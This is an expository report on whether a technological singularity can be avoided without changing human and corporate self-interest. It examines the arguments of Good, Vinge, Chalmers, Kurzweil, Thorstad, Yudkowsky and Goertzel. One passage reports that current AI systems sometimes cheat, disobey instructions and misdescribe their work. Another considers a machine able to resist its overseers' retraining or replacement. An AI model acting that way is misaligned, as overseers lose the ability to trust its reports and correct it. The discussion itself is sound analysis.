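# Whether a technological singularity can be avoided without a change in human and corporate self-interest

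## What a singularity is, and why self-interest is said to make it hard to avoid

A technological singularity is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence, or of technologically enhanced human intelligence, far beyond the human level, after which nobody could predict human affairs from the past. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers took up the idea first. Today some of the people who discuss it work at companies trying to automate AI research.

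Much of the discussion is about whether a singularity can happen at all, but there is a separate dispute about what it would take to avoid one. Some writers hold that a singularity will come only if people want it and work for it. Others hold that it will come by default, because every step towards it benefits the person, company or state that takes the step. On this view, only a change in what people and companies want could prevent it.

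### Senses of the word

Writers usually trace the idea to a remark that survives only at second hand. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to them to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life would have to take a different form. The remark is about the pace of change and doesn't mention thinking machines.

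The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote the passage. Good favored building the machine early because he thought human survival depended on it.

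The outline does not specify how large each improvement will be, though whether intelligence can grow without limit depends on this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) considers a case in which each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before. If the first gain is half of the starting intelligence, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, intelligence approaches twice its starting level but never exceeds it, even if the improvements continue forever. Walsh also objects that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at tasks. Systems that had learned to recognise speech, for example, did nothing to improve the learning method that produced them.

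*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) restates Good's argument with a workforce in place of a single machine. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the number of effective researchers, and this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It expects the loop to run through software first, because an improved program can return to research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. Four things could slow the loop: ideas that get harder to find, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The paper considers the evidence preliminary and mixed,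 but does not think it rules out an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, treated unpredictability as central to the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point at which existing models of the world must be discarded, and compared the change to the arrival of humans among the animals. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first because their job was to extrapolate and they kept finding that they could not see past it. He wrote that intelligence beyond the human level might come from AI, but also from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

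Economists define a singularity by output rather than intelligence. An economy that grows by two per cent every year is growing exponentially, which does not count as a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of faster growth. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time. The function 1/(1 − t) has the Type II shape because it grows without bound as t approaches 1, while the exponential function 2 to the power t is finite at every t. Nobody expects infinite output in a physical world, so a Type II result is best read as a prediction of extreme acceleration until something outside the model stops it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, places both explosions at the far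 end of a range that also includes a single permanent rise in the growth rate, as in the Industrial Revolution, and even a fall.

These senses overlap but are not identical. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. In this report, "singularity" means the event and "intelligence explosion" means the mechanism people most often propose for it, because one could occur without the other. Research might speed up enormously but leave the wider world recognisable if factories, laboratory experiments and regulators continued at their old pace.

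Discussions of the singularity distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. Human-level AI is at least as capable as an average person across the range of intellectual work, while superintelligence is far more capable than any person. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) suggests that the gap should be at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a lower threshold, requiring a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both concepts assume that very different minds can be ranked on something like a common scale, which critics dispute.

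### AI in late 2026

According to developers' own figures, AI systems now do a large share of the work of building new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues, who cite both figures, add that the best systems can finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take a few seconds. The same systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions and misdescribe their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Fortune (2026) reported that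 OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems improve their successors on their own.

It is harder to say how close this comes to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) grants that some version of the loop already operates, but notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the start of Good's loop, while others see tools doing what spreadsheets once did for people who worked on paper. Nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion, and forecasts of one are still changing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update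 from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Possible, likely, default, inevitable

People often conflate four claims about the singularity. A singularity is possible if neither the laws of nature nor the limits of human and machine ability rule it out. It is likely if its probability is high, taking everything into account, including what people may do to stop it. It is the default if it would happen without any special effort to cause or prevent it. It is inevitable if it would happen whatever anybody did.

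Whether an outcome is the default is a separate question from whether it is likely or inevitable. Weeds take over a garden by default, but this isn't inevitable, and it is unlikely if the owner is diligent. Once the money and masons are there, a cathedral will very probably be built, even though cathedrals are never the default.

The literature has examples of most of these combinations. In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but thought runaway growth improbable. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives odds of 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. That estimate covers only one step, and leaves open whether the successors would keep improving fast enough to matter. *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's prediction that somebody would, more probably than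 not, build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. Vinge, who wrote that paper, made the strongest claim, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He inferred that it was inevitable from its being possible, and competition was his only reason. Chalmers claimed less, that superintelligence will come unless something, such as a lack of desire, keeps agents who are able to create it from doing so.

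Müller (2020) argues in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that readers persuaded by the sceptics may still be wrong, and that with stakes this high, even a small chance of that justifies discussion.

### Motive and incentive

The claim that a singularity is the default outcome rests on self-interest, meaning action for one's own gain, whether that is a person's welfare, a company's profit or a state's power. Motives (what an agent wants) and incentives (what the agent's circumstances reward) both shape self-interested behavior, though people tend to blur the two in ordinary speech.

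Suppose a factory empties dye into a river because treating the water costs money. The damage is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who decides. If the government taxes each tonne of dye and the tax comes to more than the price of a filter, the owner buys a filter. His incentive has changed, but his motive is still profit. His motive would have changed if he had come to care about the river and bought the filter without a tax. The water is clean in both cases, so its condition doesn't show whether his incentive or his motive changed.

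Incentives need some motive to work on. A tax will not influence an owner who does not care about money. But an ordinary motive is enough, and it can stay the same while the behaviour reverses.

### The self-interest argument

The argument that a singularity will happen by default appears in many places, usually only in part. The wording below and the name "self-interest argument" are this report's own.

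1. A singularity is technically reachable.
2. Each step towards it pays whoever takes it.
3. Those who would lose by it cannot stop or outbid those who gain.
4. Motives stay as they are until it happens.

If all four premises hold, a singularity will happen. Someone who doubts the last premise, that motives will stay fixed, can still draw the weaker, more usual conclusion that a singularity will happen unless motives change.

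A singularity is "reachable" through self-interest only if each step towards it is profitable. If at some point the next improvement cost more than anyone could earn from it, progress driven by self-interest would stall there, however great the benefits of going further. The frictions that Chan and colleagues list are therefore also points where funding might run out.

The premise that each step is profitable has the most visible evidence behind it. Chan and colleagues note that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, and investors seem to agree. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reported in September that money was flooding into start-ups whose declared aim is self-improving AI. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised $650 million, and another, Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers,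 had raised $50 million. These sums show only that investors expect the steps to be profitable, and investors have been wrong about technologies before. But the argument depends mostly on that expectation, since people act on what they expect. The premise also doesn't require the last step to benefit anyone, because a company could profit from every model it released until one ruined it.

The losers might protect themselves by stopping the work, through law or force, or by outbidding those who gain from it. People downstream of the dye works could in principle pay the owner to keep the river clean, if clean water were worth more to them than the dumping saved him. But they would have to find each other, agree on shares and collect the money, and each household would be tempted to let its neighbours pay. If most of humanity is at risk, collecting the money is hopeless, and stopping the work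 is left to governments, which have rivals of their own.

The premise that motives stay fixed may not be the safest of the four, although it looks that way. In the same paragraph as the singularity remark, Ulam also reported von Neumann's thought that humanity's interests may change and its present curiosity about science may cease. And if a singularity came by one of Vinge's other routes, through brains joined to computers or through altered biology, the people who took the final steps might no longer want what people want now.

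The premises support the conclusion that a singularity will come unless motives or incentives change, not that it can be avoided only if motives change. Two of the premises describe circumstances, since whether a step pays depends on taxes, liability, prices and what rivals are doing, and whether losers can stop it depends on laws and institutions. A rule that made developers pay for the harm they cause, or an agreement between states that held everyone back at once, could make the next step not worth taking, even if people's motives stayed the same.

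A defender of the stronger version can reply that taxes and treaties also depend on a change of motive, because somebody has to want them. But people downstream who vote for a tax on dye do so because they want clean water, as they did before the factory opened. Self-interest can therefore produce a rule that restrains self-interest, provided that those who stand to lose can act together, which the third premise denies.

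## The view that a singularity needs people who want it

The self-interest argument rests on the assumption that whoever can build the next, more capable system will want to. Writers who think people would have to work to bring about a singularity doubt this. Chalmers gives the most careful account of the role of desire, because every line of his 2010 argument for a singularity includes a condition about what people want.

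### Chalmers's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build human-level AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, superintelligence will follow soon after that.

The time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

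He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, as every other organ does, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he points out that engineers can usually extend the methods that might produce human-level AI. If machine learning produced it, a better learning algorithm or longer training run would probably produce something more intelligent. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to get geniuses. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

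A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war, and motivational ones, in which able agents don't want to go on or actively want to stop. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then prove only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If people turn out to be unable to build human-level AI, for instance, that makes the first premise false rather than counting as a defeater.

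The condition "absent defeaters" in Chalmers's argument is a large exception, because he assumes that people who are able to do something will do it only if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. His premises are about what people and machines will be able to do, and don't establish that anyone will be motivated to do it. Someone who expects a singularity by default and someone who sees it as a project can therefore both accept every line of the argument. The first thinks the motivation already exists and will last unless something removes it, while the second thinks it is missing until somebody provides it.

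The argument also doesn't require anyone to want a singularity, only that somebody at each stage wants a system somewhat better than the last one. A company that wants a better programming assistant would be enough. The claim that a singularity needs people who want it is therefore much easier to defend if "it" means the next step rather than the whole event.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Programming, for example, amplifies itself if better programmers can write programs that program better than they do. It correlates with other abilities if systems that get better at programming also get better at things people care about, such as doing science or waging war. It manifests if somebody uses it to build the next system. Each of these conditions could fail, so there are three kinds of obstacle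 to a singularity.

Structural obstacles prevent self-amplification. Human intelligence might be near the highest possible level, or people might fall just short of being able to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds both unlikely because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit. He takes more seriously the possibility that each improvement is smaller than the one before.

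Correlation obstacles, in which other abilities fail to improve along with design ability, would make an intelligence explosion less interesting. For example, a system might become an extraordinary programmer but remain useless at making peace. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise with design ability. He adds that a brilliant designer that lacked some ability might still be able to design another system that had it.

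Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. He considers these the most serious of the three.

### Whether the gains keep up

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th generation.

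If the gains instead keep halving, much as in Walsh's example, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, intelligence grows to 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … times its starting level. It rises by about 20 per cent after four generations and never gets much past 21 per cent, however long the process continues. Both cases start with the same gain, so nobody could tell them apart from the first generation alone.

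The figures also assume a sensible scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that someone could turn any scale on which intelligence explodes into one on which it doesn't by taking logarithms. The thesis is interesting only if the scale roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing was only modestly better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said that the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the thesis, and that he was a little disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, about a "superteacher" who is better than any existing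 teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers. The superteacher's pupils would teach even better, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better.

Thorstad (2024) disputes the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, and so is weak evidence on whether growth will last. Using Turing as an example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

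Thorstad gives five reasons to expect growth to slow down, or at least to demand strong evidence that it won't:

- Sustained growth on this scale would be extraordinary, so the burden of proof is on those who predict it.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one.
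- One slow component holds up the rest. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.
- Energy, capital and the size of atoms limit what hardware can do.
- Exponential increases in computing power have produced, at best, steady linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

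These are good reasons to doubt that growth will continue forever, but Chalmers only needs enough generations to get far beyond the human level, and Thorstad accepts that early research often has constant or even rising returns. They disagree about whether the slowdown comes before or after superintelligence. The 2026 figures from AI developers don't settle this, because Thorstad's doubts are about how long the gains would last. Chalmers also argues that even if machines stopped getting more intelligent, they might get much faster, and a machine that did the Manhattan Project's five years of work in a second would be far beyond us in practice.

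Diminishing returns would also make motivation more important, because each step would take more resources and bring less improvement. Somebody would have to want the result badly enough to keep supplying those resources, whereas a slight wish to continue would be enough if every generation easily produced a better one.

### Why lack of desire is the likeliest obstacle

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely than situational ones. He can't rule out a war or a technological accident that ends progress. He also acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or another resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. On the motivational side, most people might lose their enthusiasm for a singularity as it came closer, and governments might use laws, money or armies to prevent it.

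Chalmers is only ranking the obstacles. He thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeater, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they didn't expect their own government to try to prevent a singularity.

The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of prevention. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people can't avert superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose delaying it until 2040. Such a delay could matter a great deal to people alive now, but it wouldn't refute Chalmers, whose "before long" allows for centuries. Reluctance would defeat his conclusion only if it lasted for generations, among people who had grown up with better computers and different worries.

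### When the builders are machines

Once machines are more intelligent than people, their desires matter too. Chalmers thinks such a machine might not want to create a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it worked out that a successor was not in its interests. He doesn't explain the second possibility, but one reason is that a more capable system with slightly different aims might overrule whoever built it. People already face this risk, and a machine that built a successor would face it too.

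Ben Goertzel, who has spent more than thirty years trying to build human-level AI, makes a similar exception. Futurism's *Matter of Time* quotes his prediction that radically superhuman AI could arrive within a few years of human-level AI, unless the machine held back its own development "out of its own conservatism".

It is hard to know how much this would help. As long as people controlled the machine, they could retrain it or use a more willing one. Its reluctance would stop them only if the machine could prevent both, and a machine able to do that would raise other worries.

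Chalmers imagines that someone who expects a singularity might instead reply that it is inevitable once a single machine greatly values creating more intelligent machines, however many others are reluctant. He concedes that this may be right if the willing machine is the first to exceed human intelligence. If others come first, they may be able to control it and prevent a singularity. The outcome then depends on what the earlier machines value and how powerful they are, which Chalmers doesn't claim to know.

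Goertzel has proposed deliberately putting a machine in charge. His "AI Nanny" would be more intelligent than people and would detect and prevent attempts to build anything similar until people understood the risks better. In his reply, Chalmers took the idea seriously but doubted that the nanny would be ready in time. It would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was finished. A huge worldwide project might keep ahead, but "one rogue breakaway project" could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. Elsewhere in the reply, he says it is probably inevitable that somebody will eventually build a machine more intelligent than people and leave it unconfined.

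That remark is in tension with his view that a lack of desire is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity. Most people and machines could lack that desire without preventing one, if the few who had it were able to act.

### The singularity as a project

Some people who wanted a singularity organised to bring one about. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the technology, effort and resources he thought a singularity would require, and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute began in July 2000. By then he had also written *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Yudkowsky rejected an earlier definition that included anyone who believed technological progress would cause a singularity,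 because he thought a Singularitarian had to act, and to create opportunities to act if there were none.

He was equally firm that a singularity is not destiny. He wrote that it would be a natural event in the sense that it would happen because people made it happen.

But *The Singularitarian Principles* also contains the opposite view. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survives another thousand years, somebody will eventually build an AI or tinker with human brains, whatever safeguards exist. He opposed bans on dangerous technologies because he expected rogue states or terrorists to develop them anyway. So he thought people like him could make a singularity come sooner, and perhaps before something worse happened, but not that it depended on them. This weaker claim is compatible with the view that a singularity will come by default.

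Goertzel made his forecast conditional on effort. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from a conference that he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now joked that he had seven years left. The caveat was that it would take ten years if people really tried. He later called a collection of essays *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try*. The first ten years ended in 2016 without a singularity, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because Goertzel can say that people didn't try hard enough. To test it, someone would have to say in advance how much effort counts as really trying.

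On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In 2025 he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel is still trying to build it. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) writes as the head of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. He told Shapira, in *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, that he expects human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it, and he argued for going faster.

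He also doubts that commercial rivalry will be enough. Vedomosti's *Безработица и голод* (2026) reports his view that the breakthrough will come from pooling specialists and servers around the world. On an Info-Tech Research Group podcast, he discussed how corporate incentives drive innovation but also limit research into genuinely general AI. If he is right, the premise that every step is profitable for whoever takes it is false for some important steps, and people with other motives would have to take those. Investment in start-ups working on self-improving AI is evidence against his view, since it funds the kind of research he thinks companies neglect.

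### Whose will counts

"People want a singularity" could mean that most people do, or that a few do and can act on it. A few may be enough to build one. Yudkowsky wrote that if every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. Preventing a singularity is much more demanding, because nearly everyone able to build one has to refrain.

Suppose ten developers could each build the next system alone, and each has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, independently of the others. The chance that all ten abstain is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one builds the system is therefore about 65 per cent, even though each developer is very likely to abstain.

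For a 90 per cent chance that none of ten developers builds the technology, each would need about a 99 per cent chance of abstaining. If they faced the same choice every year, and the chance that all of them abstained was 90 per cent each year, the chance of ten years passing without anyone building it would be about 35 per cent.

Real developers' decisions aren't independent. Developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and worry about the same laws, so a frightening accident might deter them all at once. If they always decided alike, the chance that all of them abstained would be 90 per cent instead of 35. But the chance could also fall below 35 per cent if each developer's withdrawal made the prize more attractive to those who remained.

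The example also assumes that a developer needs nobody's help, but somebody has to supply the chips, electricity and money. If a developer needed all of ten suppliers, and each was 90 per cent likely to agree, the system would get built only 35 per cent of the time. A supplier can block the project this way only if the developer can't go to another one. A few willing developers are enough when they can buy what they need from people who don't care about a singularity either way.

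### Unselfish builders

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, called a problem of this kind the "unilateralist's curse". In their version, all the agents are altruists. Each can take a step that affects everyone, and decides by privately judging whether it would do more good than harm. Because one agent is enough to take the step, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of it, and that agent is likely to be too optimistic.

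Suppose the next system would do more harm than good, and each of ten well-meaning developers has a 90 per cent chance of seeing this. In about 65 per cent of cases, at least one of them gets it wrong and builds the system, believing it will benefit humanity. If the ten agreed to build only when a majority was in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about one in 7,000. This improvement would come from no longer letting any one developer decide for all, without any change in their motives or judgement.

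*The Singularitarian Principles* gives several unselfish reasons to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and hoped that superintelligence would end death, poverty, cruelty and disease. He thought that humanity would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He even argued that a singularity certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, might be a worthwhile goal if something better took our place.

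Altruism and ambition can also be difficult to separate. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, the head of OpenAI called AI the most interesting and important work he could imagine, and said he wanted to make sure that other companies' "quite terrifying" visions of the future didn't come about. An executive's account of his own motives is weak evidence. But someone who believed that a rival was about to build something terrible would have an unselfish reason to build first, and would behave much like someone who wanted to win.

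Less selfishness would still lower the chance that someone builds. If eight of the ten developers were motivated only by money and stopped caring about it, two would be left, and the chance that both abstained would be 81 per cent. The remaining developers might also struggle to raise funds from investors who no longer cared about returns. But this would not guarantee that nobody builds, because becoming more altruistic would not make the altruists stop wanting to build.

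A change of belief might remove the will to build superintelligence even if the builder's motive stays the same. The self-interest argument leaves out this possibility. The young Yudkowsky wanted to save humanity and thought superintelligence was the way to do it. At one point he was sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. He came to think that a self-improving mind would tend to keep whatever goals it started with, so everything could depend on the goals of the first one. As far as his writing shows, he still wants to save humanity, but he now wants everybody to stop trying to build superintelligence. His change of mind removed only one willing builder, though, and Goertzel is still working on it.

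## The view that technology advances by default

Many writers expect that when one person gives up on building a powerful technology such as superintelligence, others will carry on, and they conclude that technology advances by default. They rely on different mechanisms, though, which fail under different conditions. For example, a long trend can flatten while competition remains fierce, and rivals can stop competing even though the technology is still physically possible.

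### If one country stops, another goes on

Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that banning the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

Vinge (1993) reasoned in the same way about safety in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed magazine version of the paper. He considered building rules into a machine to keep it harmless, but expected that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

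This claim is about motives and incentives, and it depends on physics only in assuming that a singularity is possible. Vinge wrote that if it weren't, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work needed for further improvement. Computers kept getting more powerful, so that sign didn't appear.

The argument works best against a ban by one country. If France forbade a profitable kind of automation and Germany allowed it, German companies would get it first. But if every government forbade it, "someone else" would have to be a group that could hide from all of them, or a government that broke its own ban. A few clever people with ordinary computers might be able to hide, but a project that needed large factories and a power station would be much harder to hide. Perhaps Vinge thought that governments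 would cheat because each would fear the others' secret projects more than its own. That is plausible, but it depends on how well governments can monitor one another, which he didn't discuss.

To refute him, one would need an example of a feasible technology that offered a large advantage but that all the competitors left alone for a long time. A technology that states gave up because it was useless to them wouldn't count.

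Vinge thought that people could influence what kind of singularity happens, but not whether one does. He called humans "the initiators" and noted that small things set off even the largest avalanche. People could influence the conditions in which a singularity began and so perhaps make it less harmful, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Curves that nobody steers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied more on history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). His law combines two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so progress speeds up. In the second, people invest more in a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful, which speeds up progress further.

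A method follows an S-curve, in which improvement is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method reaches its limits. Kurzweil gave the example of vacuum tubes in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Transistors replaced the tubes when engineers could no longer shrink them and still maintain the vacuum. He counted five methods in a century of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and argued that the pressure to find a new method grows as the old one nears its limits. Each new S-curve starts where the last one flattens, so the overall curve keeps rising.

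Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers to support this view. The computing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. No single person or company planned this trend, and he found it remarkable that so many separate struggles between inventors and companies produced such a smooth line.

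*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a claim that the singularity is inevitable. It quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil also called the singularity humanity's destiny, although he said in the 2001 essay that this was an observation about the result, not the basis for his predictions.

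People have made such extrapolations before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, gives the example of the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after noticing how quickly coal extraction was doubling. Adams later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

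Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model, and it is useful for seeing what the law depends on. He assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. New knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to computing power multiplied by N, the amount people spend on it. With a constant k, this gives

dW/dt = k × N × W

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows exponentially if spending stays constant. He assumes that spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially too. He calls this "double" exponential growth. His equations imply it, but the solution he printed has time squared in the exponent and so grows more slowly.

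Suppose knowledge would double every year if spending stayed constant. The table gives knowledge as a multiple of its starting level, depending on what happens to spending.

| Spending | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Doubles every year | 2.7 | 20 | about 1,100 |
| Halves every year | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

If spending keeps halving, knowledge never rises much above 2.7 times its starting level. The explosive version of the law therefore depends on what people will pay for.

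Kurzweil defended that assumption by appealing to self-interest. He called "economic imperative" the main force behind technology, and expected human-level machines to result from millions of small advances, each with its own economic justification. He cited his speech-recognition company, where each slightly more intelligent version of the product sold better than the last. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. Three competitors survived by staying close to one another in quality, while others fell behind and went out of business. He concluded that to stop the advance, people "would have to repeal capitalism" and every trace of economic competition.

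Kurzweil's law is a claim about history, which he explains with a claim about motives. One of his examples shows that the motive can weaken. He agreed with Lanier that transport was at the top of an S-curve, but said this was mainly because people could increasingly meet their needs through better communications, so there was little pressure to find a new way to travel. If he is right, a new S-curve starts only when enough people want what it would bring. Machine intelligence could stall in the same way if systems too weak to start an intelligence explosion gave people everything they were willing to pay for.

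Kurzweil also thought that people could refuse particular inventions. He opposed giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, because work would continue underground among less responsible people. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment. It isn't obvious whether self-improving AI counts as a particular invention or a whole field. If it is a single dangerous invention, Kurzweil's principle allows people to give it up and keep the rest of computing, but if every improvement in ordinary software leads towards it, they would have to give up the field.

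A long slowdown across computing, with no new method to end it, would refute the law. But it is hard to know how long the slowdown must last, because a defender can always say that the next S-curve is about to begin.

### Whether the curve flattens

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data on long-term change Kurzweil used in a later book, thinks the rising curve is only the middle of a larger S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis and others argue that anything subject to competition has natural limits or faces diminishing returns. Competition plays the opposite role in Vinge's argument. A population of rabbits grows quickly while there is plenty of grass, but competition for the grass eventually stops the growth. Kurzweil responded to this comparison by saying that technology makes its own resources, because each stage provides better tools for the next.

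Early data make it hard to tell whether growth will continue or level off. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. One that starts the same way but follows an S-curve towards a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are more than 32,000 and 970. Anyone measuring during the first five years would need very good data to detect the ceiling.

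Finding the ceiling is also difficult, as Modis's record shows. In 2005, he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72 per cent, though he said this figure was only notional. Fisher and Severini report that the share is now about 92 per cent in the United States and still rising. They also object that a percentage has a built-in maximum but the history of technology doesn't, so fitting an S-curve to all of that history assumes a limit in advance. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil, who assumed that no limit was close enough to matter.

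Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. This is a major concession, but a singularity could still occur if progress levels off only after machines far surpass people. The same question of timing applies to Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion. If Modis is right that progress will level off before then, there will be no singularity, even without a decision to prevent one.

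Fisher and Severini describe the dispute as one about bottlenecks and innovations. Progress accelerates if innovations remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear, stays steady if they remove them at the same rate, and stagnates if they remove them more slowly. They cite an estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by more than 5 per cent a year, to keep discoveries coming at the same pace. Steady progress would then depend on people's willingness to pay for more and more researchers, human or artificial, though they may well do so for profit.

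### Everything possible, given enough time

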